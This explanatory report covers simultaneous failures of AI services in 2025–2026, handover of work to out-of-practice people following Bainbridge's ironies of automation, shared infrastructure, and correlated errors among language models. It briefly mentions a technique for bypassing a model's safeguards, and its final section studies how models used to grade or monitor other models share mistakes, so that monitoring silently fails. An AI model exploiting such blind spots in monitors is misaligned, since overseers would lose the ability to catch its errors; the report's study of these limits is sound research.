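# Simultaneous failure of AI systems and the return of their work to people

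## What does it mean for AI systems to fail together and hand work back to people?

On a Friday in April 2026, more than 60 people at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's automated safeguards had suspended their accounts for supposedly breaking its usage policy. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reported that the notice did not say which rule Belo had broken, and that the only way to object was a Google Form. "We simply got an email, and that was it, goodbye Claude," Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, said in Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* (2026). The staff lost workflows and data as well as the chat window, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an AI-written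 entry in a public database of AI incidents. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reported that the suspension was a false positive.

Belo was one firm, but simultaneous failure of AI systems means that many organisations lose a working AI system in the same period, whether they all use the same one or each has its own. Some of the work those systems did can wait, some can go to another machine, and the rest returns to people. A handover is the return of a task, or of control over a system, from a machine to a person. The fallback is whatever person or system does the work while the main system cannot. Understanding simultaneous failure of AI requires both reliability engineering, where researchers have long studied why machines break at the same moment, and psychology, where they have long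 studied how people cope when a machine stops doing something for them.

Simultaneous failure matters more each year because so many people now use AI systems. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, including over half the population in some countries but probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It also found that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. However, use is a poor guide to dependence, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe loses very little in an outage.

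### Three kinds of failure

The most obvious failure is a service that stops. On 28 April 2026 users could not open Claude's website, and software that calls the model through Anthropic's programming interface got errors. Anthropic's incident record, *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026), dates the trouble from 17:34 to 18:52 UTC, or 78 minutes. Another outage followed on 2 June. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) noted the jokes about engineers having to "actually write code" again, and listed what such an outage interrupts inside a firm. Development slows because programmers lose their automated partner, and the bots that sort customers' requests are disrupted too. This is inconvenient, but everybody knows about it, because the error messages show that a person needs to step in.

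A service can also keep running but give worse or wrong answers. In April 2026, after weeks of user complaints, Anthropic attributed a month-long decline in Claude Code, its programming tool, to its own engineering missteps (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). A programmer who gets a poor answer during such a decline has to work out whether the cause is the tool, the request or the difficulty of the problem. Without a declared outage, nobody calls for a handover, and the bad work passes into whatever depends on it. This is probably the worst of the three kinds of failure for the people who eventually have to clear up, because they take over the task along with an unknown number of past mistakes.

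The last kind is deliberate withdrawal, where the model works but somebody, such as a regulator, decides that it should not be available. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order, effective immediately, barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company believed the government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it disputed the government's reasoning, arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws without such a technique. The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts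 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Providers withdraw service too. Belo's suspension is a borderline example, because a deliberate safeguard triggered it by mistake. Users can also choose to stop using a system. In October 2026, Meta and Microsoft wanted their employees to stop using Claude, as part of an effort to rely less on other companies' AI, according to Hale (2026), in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*. Users who leave by choice can usually pick the date and prepare, so this is the mildest case, unless a security scare makes many firms stop at the same time.

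The distinction affects how service can be restored. Engineers can repair a stopped service, and in April they did so in little over an hour. When the June order took effect, nothing had broken for them to repair, so customers had to wait for a government to change its decision. A different company's model would have helped those customers, as would an older one from Anthropic, whose other models stayed available throughout, but a spare data centre would not have.

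### Why failures coincide

Separate organisations can lose their AI systems at the same time for three quite different reasons.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several systems because of one shared fault, dependency or outside event. For example, the order of 12 June cut off customers all over the world from the same two models that evening, through no fault of their own. A firm that pays for two AI services so that one can back up the other is much less protected than it thinks if the two share a cause of failure. Suppose each service is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, which is under an hour a year. If only a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a shared cause, both are down together at least 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year.

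In a cascading failure, one system's breakdown spreads by overloading other systems or cutting off something they need. The standard example from finance is the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of local banks set off failures elsewhere. With AI, the customers of a service that has gone down might all switch to its rival and overload it, or an automated process might stall while waiting for another's output. A cascade takes time to spread, if only minutes, which leaves a chance to interrupt it. A common cause can affect systems everywhere at once, and the only protection is to have been separate from it beforehand.

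Correlated errors are mistakes that different systems tend to make on the same cases. The systems keep running, and the errors don't spread from one to another. For example, two banks might buy credit-scoring models from two vendors and reject the same creditworthy applicant because both models learned from similar data. The second bank's decision would then not be an independent assessment of the applicant.

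Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, classify these failures differently, using four levels: failures of a single, widely adopted model, synchronised failures of several models, and separate levels for AI inside large platforms and AI inside institutions such as courts and banks. The single-model level describes what other researchers call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. They argue that if a leading language model gives systematically biased answers, the bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. The multi-model level covers institutions whose models have similar training data or architectures, and which therefore act alike and make markets more volatile under stress.

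Their conceptual scheme for regulators shows that systemic risk does not belong only to the largest models. For someone preparing for a failure, though, the mechanism of failure matters more than the number of models. A second supplier protects well against a fault in the first supplier's software, but it does little about errors that both suppliers' models share, and in a cascade it may be the next to fail. The mechanism can also be hard to establish from outside. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on 3 September 2026, public information did not confirm a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

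### Bainbridge's argument

A founding text on handing work back to people is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automating a process can increase the problems with human operators that it was meant to eliminate.

In this argument, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These tasks amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

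People are bad at monitoring displays where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear how reliable that assessment is.

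Taking over is harder still, because it requires abilities that operators stop practising once a process is automated. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an unpractised one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have had those skills.

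An operator taking over also needs what researchers now call situation awareness, which is knowledge of what a system is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who is out of the loop, having stopped following the process because a machine runs it, has no such preparation time when an alarm sounds. He has only the time budget, the interval between the request to take over and the moment control is needed. If it is short, he acts on very little information. A handover usually means that something has gone wrong and the usual actions won't work, so he should be more skilled and less busy than average.

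Bainbridge concluded from this that the automated systems that hardly ever need a person may need the most spending on training, and she called this perhaps the final irony. Operators of these systems no longer get any practice from the work itself, while operators at a plant with constant alarms keep up their skills without extra training.

Engineers often praise graceful degradation, in which a system loses function safely and in stages instead of all at once. Bainbridge opposed building it into computers because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. "Automatic systems should fail obviously," she wrote. A system can do both if it alerts people at each stage as it loses function. Claude Code's bad month is an example of degradation without those alerts.

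Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, thought Bainbridge's argument about control rooms was worth testing against three later areas of technology because society had become so dependent on complex systems. A more recent essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies it to white-collar work, where AI agents do the job and a person monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. The two settings are very similar, but they can differ in how much time people have to respond. Bainbridge allowed that the problem is smaller where a process can simply shut down at little cost, and she ended by saying that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A lawyer whose drafting tool fails may have days to respond, while someone who screens payments for fraud may have seconds. Her argument applies much more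 strongly to payment screening, so the danger depends on how much of the work that AI does is similarly urgent.

Bainbridge's paper was also an argument, based on other people's studies and her own knowledge of industrial plants. She did not run an experiment to measure how much skill an operator loses, or how fast.

### From dependence to failed handover

Bainbridge's operator had one plant to worry about and could perhaps call a more experienced colleague. When AI systems fail simultaneously, that colleague is unavailable because she has her own work to take over. Organisations come to depend on the same few models and suppliers, so their systems tend to fail in the same hours. Many tasks then return at once to people who are out of practice because they have long relied on those systems.

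The chain is plausible, but each link in it is an empirical claim that could be weak or false. For example, dependence on a shared service makes failures coincide, but it may also reduce them. A thousand firms that share one well-run service will go down together, but they may go down less often, and lose fewer hours in total, than if each ran its own system. Outage records can settle whether the reduction or the coincidence is the larger effect, and whether services that look separate really are.

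Simultaneous failures do not always send work back to people. When Fable 5 became unavailable, customers could switch to another of Anthropic's models. Fable 5 was also only three days old, and few firms can have rebuilt their work around it by then. The same order against a model that had run a company's customer service for a year would be a far better test of whether work returns to people. Companies are now arranging that kind of dependence. Anthropic has announced that the services firm TCS will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build products on it for banks and hospitals.

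Deskilling is a decline in people's unaided ability caused by relying on a machine. Showing that it has happened requires evidence about the same people, or comparable ones, with and without the machine. Some people may keep their skills for years. Others, such as newcomers who learned the job with an AI system, never had those skills, so they have not been deskilled in the ordinary sense, but the organisation still lacks people who can do the work unaided when the system fails. The number of people matters as well as their skill. A firm that lets staff go because AI now does their work becomes more dependent on AI and also has fewer people to fall back on. If its competitors do the same, there will be few people to borrow or hire when the service stops.

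## Why do separate AI services stop at the same time?

An AI model's answer passes through several layers of equipment and software before it reaches the user, and rival AI companies buy some of those layers from the same suppliers or from each other. A firm that uses Claude every day and keeps an OpenAI account in reserve may therefore depend on a single data centre, cloud region or network company for both services, and it usually cannot find out whether it does.

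### What rivals share

Electricity is the lowest layer that AI services depend on. Large AI computing jobs make a data centre's power demand swing sharply, and Fortune (2026) reported that the swings damage equipment on site. One of its sources said gas-fired turbines had developed cracks at Colossus, the computing site in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built for its Grok model. A fault like that affects only the machines at one site, so it shouldn't affect a rival's service unless the rival also has machines there.

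Separate AI services increasingly depend on the same supplier of computing capacity. Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns xAI and runs the AI business as SpaceXAI. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro. The data centre's hardware was not uniform enough to join a larger training cluster, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Google has a similar deal, and Reflection AI, a start-up, agreed to pay $150 million a month until May 2029, as Curry (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*. SpaceX's AI revenue, including leases, nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Gerut (2026) in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

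The company that leases computing capacity to Anthropic also sells a chatbot that competes with Claude. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and said of the capacity that "we might need it back at some point". An AI service that shares a building with others can therefore lose capacity because the owner takes it back, as well as through a breakdown that affects them all.

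AI services also depend on cloud companies, which rent out computers and storage. Anthropic relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft, according to ITPro. Ordinary work at a supplier can interrupt an AI service. On 19 July 2026, cloud maintenance cut the capacity of an internal service in one region, and some people could not load their ChatGPT conversations for most of an hour, according to OpenAI (2026).

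The network layer carries requests and answers between the user and the model. On 23 July, network maintenance went wrong at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers and disrupted traffic in one region for three and a half hours. After service returned, the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, in which somebody floods a site with traffic, caused a second wave of disruption, according to OpenAI (2026). In another case, OpenAI found that similar defences had blocked some of the files a browser needs to display ChatGPT's replies. Up to 20% of page loads were blank, although the model had written its answer.

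Rival AI services have failed together because they relied on the same network provider. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large share of the web, sent its bot-detection software an oversized file that crashed it. ChatGPT and Claude both became hard to reach, although nothing was wrong with their models. A customer who switched from one to the other would have run into the same fault.

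The top layer that these services share is the model provider. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. A law firm's drafting tool and a shop's customer-service bot can come from different vendors and still call the same model. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) compares this with the older worry about banks relying on a few cloud providers. He argues that the infrastructure that model companies rely on is even more concentrated, and that no single firm can see the shared dependency on its own.

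Simultaneous failures matter to insurers because their business fails if too many customers claim at once. Trout and colleagues, a group from insurers, universities and AI companies, list losses from failures of upstream AI providers among the risks that are currently uninsurable, and advise insurers to exclude these losses for now.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September, US time, three of the best-known AI services failed within an hour and a half of each other. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* gives the length of Grok's outage. The other details come from Xinhua and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

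| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Errors ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | 16:16 | an "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | an outage at the Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | fix at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | a routing error |

In the most suggestive statement, SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and added, "We'd also like to apologize to our impacted compute partners." It did not name the partners or disclose what had failed in Memphis. Musk promised "corrective action". On the same day, Shopifreaks' *SpaceX replaces AI data center leaders with rocket executives after reliability problems* (2026) relayed a report by The Information about the company's sites in Tennessee and Mississippi. People familiar with the work said the sites had been built in a rush and had run for months without backup cooling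 or power.

OpenAI blamed a routing error for making ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, unavailable to some users. Anthropic told Gizmodo that an infrastructure issue had caused a partial outage of Claude's website, programming interface and work tools, but it did not say whose infrastructure. Neither company cited an outside cause when WIRED asked. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no matching incident in Google's service history, so Gemini probably did not fail with the others.

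### A shared building, moving users or chance

Claude and Grok most likely stopped together because they shared a data centre. Anthropic was renting computers from SpaceX in Memphis, the Memphis centre failed, and SpaceX apologised to its tenants. The two services also began failing about seven minutes apart. Claude had at least three incidents in August 2026, and if incidents began at random at that rate, the chance of one starting within seven minutes of Grok's outage, before or after, would be about one in a thousand. Claude's errors seem to have started slightly before Grok's, but this is only weak evidence against a shared cause because companies often estimate start times afterwards.

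The error messages are also consistent with a loss of computing capacity. Claude users saw "529 Overloaded" errors, according to an automatic summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), as one would expect if the service were trying to serve everybody with less capacity. A sudden rise in demand would produce the same message, though, so it is only a hint.

Some evidence points the other way. Fortune (2026) judged in May that Anthropic almost certainly had fallback plans, since the leading AI companies do not usually rely on a single data-centre source for their whole product. If so, the plans did not prevent nearly three hours of errors, though they may have kept the outage partial. Anthropic has not confirmed the link, and no later account from Anthropic or SpaceXAI appears to have settled the matter or explained what broke in Memphis.

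OpenAI's outage is harder to explain this way. No reports place OpenAI's computers in Memphis, and in May Musk was suing the company's leadership. ITPro reported that some people on X therefore proposed a domino effect, or cascading failure, in which Claude and Grok users switched to ChatGPT when those services went down and overloaded it.

The timing does not fit very well with the idea that users displaced from Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after theirs, whereas people who find a chatbot down can open another within minutes. OpenAI's fix also went in at 15:17, when Claude was still an hour from recovery and Grok nearly two. Any displaced users would still have been there, so they were probably not the main problem. OpenAI did record more errors later that morning, and extra traffic may have contributed to those. But OpenAI named a routing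 error as the cause, and it has had routing problems without an influx of users from competitors. In late July 2026, according to OpenAI, an incompatible configuration update changed its routing and disrupted ChatGPT in the middle of the American night.

The remaining explanation is chance, which is plausible because AI services fail so often. OpenAI had four incidents in four days that July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). According to Rigsby's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*, the failure on 3 September was ChatGPT's second that week. If ChatGPT has two incidents a week, the chance that one begins during any particular three-hour outage at another service is about 3.6%. If Claude has three such outages a month, a ChatGPT incident will begin during one of them roughly once a year by chance,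 and more often if both companies tend to cause outages during working hours.

The known overlaps are consistent with that. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, all had trouble one morning in June 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026) reported another overlap on 20 April 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, rightly called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down at once. But if trouble at one building in Memphis stopped both Claude and Grok, only OpenAI's failure was a coincidence. That is probably what happened, though the explanation for Memphis is more certain than the one for OpenAI.

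### When users move to a rival

A domino effect probably did not cause OpenAI's failure in September, but it could cause a future failure, depending mostly on how much spare capacity the remaining services have.

Suppose three providers of equal size each run at a fraction *u* of their capacity. If one fails and its users divide equally between the other two, the load on each rises to 1.5*u*, which exceeds capacity if *u* was more than two-thirds. Providers that were 60% full would rise to 90% and keep working, but providers that were 80% full would receive 120% of the demand they can serve. If one of those then collapsed, the last provider would receive the demand of all three, 2.4 times its capacity.

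With *n* equal providers, each can run up to (*n* − 1)/*n* full and the others can still absorb its work if it fails. For ten providers, that limit is 90%. A concentrated market has to keep a larger share of its computers idle to be equally safe, and no provider has much reason to pay for idle computers for its competitors' customers.

Real markets can be more or less vulnerable than this example. Many users will wait instead of switching, and if only a fifth of them move, the safe limit for three providers rises from 67% to about 91%. But providers are not equal in size. If a company with 60% of the market fails and two rivals have 20% each, full switching would multiply each rival's traffic by two and a half. Perplexity may have had a similar surge in June 2024. While ChatGPT was down, Perplexity's site displayed a message containing the words "reached our capacity", according to Kowatek's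 *AI apocalypse?*. The message could also be a stock page that appears whenever the site breaks.

Software can add to the surge because programs often retry automatically after an error. OpenAI reported that such retries temporarily increased traffic after a faulty deployment removed a setting its servers needed to route requests. An overload can also happen when there are enough computers. On another occasion, a routing change sent far more web traffic than intended to a small part of OpenAI's available capacity. People could not load ChatGPT for about 40 minutes, and OpenAI's existing safeguards did not stop it.

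A provider can protect itself by turning away requests above a limit. This stops the cascade, but is likely to turn away people who came looking for a backup.

### CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services

Two earlier failures are better documented than the September outage, since in both cases the company responsible published a detailed account of the cause.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its Falcon software on Windows computers. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system to catch attackers, so when it crashed, the whole computer crashed too. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines that airlines, hospitals and banks relied on. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

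CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many of the machines were stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting and could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair each one by hand, which took days in some places. The victims were in different industries and countries and had little in common except a security supplier. A second cloud or AI provider would not have helped an employee whose own computer would not start.

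Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, failed on 20 October 2025 because of a fault in the automated system that updates the network address of DynamoDB, one of its database services. Two parts of that system ran at the same moment and interfered with each other, leaving the address for the Northern Virginia region blank. The database still worked, but other software could not find it. The automated system could not correct the error, so engineers had to do it by hand.

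They restored the address within about three hours, but the rest of the recovery took most of the day because the common-cause failure had turned into a cascade. The system that starts new virtual servers in that region also relied on DynamoDB and had built up a backlog it could not clear. Snapchat, Signal, Perplexity and many other services stopped, and Perplexity's chief executive publicly blamed AWS. Perplexity's users had no particular reason to know that their search engine depended on a database in Virginia.

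In both cases the systems that shared the fault failed close together, when the supplier did. Claude and Grok fit that pattern on 3 September, but ChatGPT does not. CircleID also noted that AWS, Microsoft's cloud and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents that morning. This makes a hidden fault under all three AI services less likely, though a smaller supplier could have failed without appearing on any of those status pages.

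### How much a shared cause costs

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this problem, the beta-factor model, which they developed in the 1970s for the backup systems of nuclear plants. Let *q* be the share of time for which each of two services is down, and let β be the share of that downtime that comes from a cause common to both. The common cause takes both down for βq of the time. Each service is also down for (1 − β)q of the time for reasons of its own, and these separate failures overlap by chance for ((1 − β)q)² of the time. So both services are down together for

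βq + ((1 − β)q)²

of the time. With *q* at 1% and β at 10%, the two terms are 0.1% and 0.0081%. Together they come to about 0.108%, eleven times the figure for independent services.

| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Both services down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.020% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.108% | 9.5 |
| 30% | 0.305% | 27 |
| 100% | 1% | 88 |

Even a 1% share of common causes doubles the time when both services are down. Once β is well above *q*, almost all the joint downtime comes from the common cause, and extra providers that share it help little. In the example, adding a third such service reduces the joint downtime only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Moving one of the two services out of the shared building would reduce it much more.

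Nobody seems to have measured β for AI services, and the model doesn't supply it, but the Claude incidents of late summer 2026 allow a very rough guess. *Degraded performance of multiple models* (Pulsetic, 2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, lists about seven hours of poor performance on 5 August. Pulsetic also lists an incident of an hour and a half on 13 August (Pulsetic, 2026) and one of nearly three and a half hours on 24 August (Pulsetic, 2026). With the errors of 3 September, the total is about 15 hours. If the Memphis fault caused the September errors, about a fifth of that time had a cause in common with Grok's trouble. Four incidents are a tiny sample, and the true figure is likely to be lower because the sample includes the outage that prompted the question. Still, 10% is not an outlandish assumption for two services that share a building, though it may be too high for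 Claude and ChatGPT.

The model also crudely treats a common cause as all or nothing. The Memphis fault, if it did reach Claude, left part of the service running.

Sharing an AI service can still be good for an individual firm. Suppose a thousand firms each run their own AI system, and each system is down 2% of the time. About 20 firms are without AI at any moment, and hardly ever more than 40. If they all move to one professionally run service that is down 1% of the time, every firm halves its downtime, but for 88 hours a year all thousand are without AI together. Each firm gains from the move, while the burden falls on whoever has to cope with a thousand simultaneous failures, so firms acting separately will tend to share more than is good for them as a group.

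### The value of a second provider

Developers can object that many of them already keep a second provider available and can switch to it within minutes. On the figures above, with β at 10%, a backup cuts the time without any service from 88 hours a year to nine and a half, a reduction of nearly nine-tenths. Two independent services would cut it further, to 53 minutes.

A second provider would also have helped on 3 September. OpenAI's routing error began about 80 minutes after Claude's first errors, so a firm that switched from Claude to ChatGPT immediately would have avoided slightly less than half of Claude's outage, and perhaps more if the routing error did not affect it. A firm that switched to Gemini might hardly have noticed the outage. Grok would not have helped as a backup for Claude, and a firm would have had to follow the business news closely to understand why before that morning.

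Some organisations had both Claude and OpenAI and still ran into trouble. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a notice from the university's IT office, covers problems with both services on the same day. The office reported Claude restored while it was still monitoring OpenAI's recovery. It confirmed that the OpenAI problem was over at 18:33 UTC, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had closed its own incident.

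The developers' answer is strongest for products that use several models every day. The Information reported that OpenAI pulled its models in August 2026 from Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had bought. Cursor said that OpenAI's models made up a tiny part of its business. A company in that position already sends live work to other companies' models and knows how well they do it.

A backup account with a second provider is much less useful if the firm never uses it. Providers limit how many requests a customer may send, and a limit that suits occasional testing will be too low for a whole company's traffic. Instructions tuned for one model may work badly on another. Someone must also have approved the second provider to handle customers' data. Shelby describes an AI system that is accurate, fair and well documented but still a severe liability, because the firm has never rehearsed working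 without its one provider. Firms can easily put off that rehearsal because skipping it causes no immediate problems.

Another weakness of automatic switching is that it usually reacts to errors. A model that keeps answering promptly while its answers get worse, as happened with Claude Code in the spring of 2026, does not trigger such a switch. Engineers call this a grey failure, and Shelby thinks AI makes it the norm. To catch it, a firm has to keep checking the quality of the answers, which is more work than checking that they arrive.

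A backup is most useful when its underlying layers differ from the main service's, and having a different supplier is weak evidence that they do. A smaller model on the firm's own computers would have kept running through the Cloudflare, AWS and Memphis failures, though not through CrowdStrike's if those computers ran Falcon on Windows. It would probably be weaker than the main model, but good enough for many tasks for an afternoon. Separate equipment does not make the two models' answers independent, because both may have learned from much the same data.

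## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A wrong answer looks like a right one and, unlike an outage, produces no error message, so firms have to check answers to catch mistakes, often with a second AI model. Developers routinely use language models to grade other models' answers, filter their training data and monitor them in use. If both models make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation, so nobody hands the work back to a person.

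Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement, and they give a formula for it. Suppose one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and another accepts a share p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if an error by one tells us nothing about the other. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

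Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the better model errs only where the other does too, both accept 5%, which is ten times as many, although each model's error rate is the same when tested alone. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models from a set of 15 openly available ones. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false.

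Checking for contradictions can reveal some of these errors without an answer key. If a model agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, one of its answers must be wrong. But if two models both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, and the check misses the error.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models label 100 items from school maths tutoring conversations to show what had gone wrong for the student. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that human raters had settled on. Comparing the models only with each other would have made their labels seem much better than they were.

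### How often two models err alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and one by Stanford's HELM project (71 models, 14,042 questions). They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

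Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They left out the other questions because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. On HELM, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. One pair on HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of their joint errors, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

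Models made more similar errors when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by nearly 8. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. On HELM, accuracy was a much stronger predictor of similar errors than a shared developer.

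Other studies also find that using models from different companies does little to make their errors more independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models estimate unknown quantities, found no detectable difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Gorbett and colleagues did find that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation, but false agreement hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgements and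 rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Choosing models by how they behave works better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten tests, though the difference was usually fewer than two answers in a hundred.

Even when better models' errors are more correlated, their shared mistakes can become rarer because they make fewer errors overall. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, the formula above implies that both are wrong on 8.8% of cases. If they are each wrong 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 3.1%. But disagreement between the models exposes 56% of each model's errors in the first pair and only 38% in the second. As models improve, users will probably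 meet fewer shared mistakes, while a second model catches a smaller fraction of the mistakes that remain.

### How many opinions ten models are worth

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a prediction market in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, bet against each other on the answers to questions. The market price served as the group's joint estimate. Ten copies got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% that one copy got alone. The copies' errors correlated at about 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

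That number comes from a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys. Suppose *N* forecasters each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors has *N* terms of σ², one for each forecaster, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of their average error:

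σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*.

If the forecasters were independent, the average of *M* of them would have variance σ²/*M*. The two are equal when

*M* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

and this *M* is the effective number of forecasters. Across four small models that Begin and colleagues tested, copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. For ten copies, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.68 = 7.12, and the effective number is 10/7.12, or 1.40. Adding copies barely helps, since *M* can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.47 here. In the experiment, the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the market grew from 5 copies to 40.

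Different models' errors were less correlated, at 0.40, which makes ten models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Part of the similarity comes from preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80, so a change in training might also make models' errors less alike. These results come from small models and questions about popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate the similarity.

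Kohli's nine models were larger and came from different companies, but they were still equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

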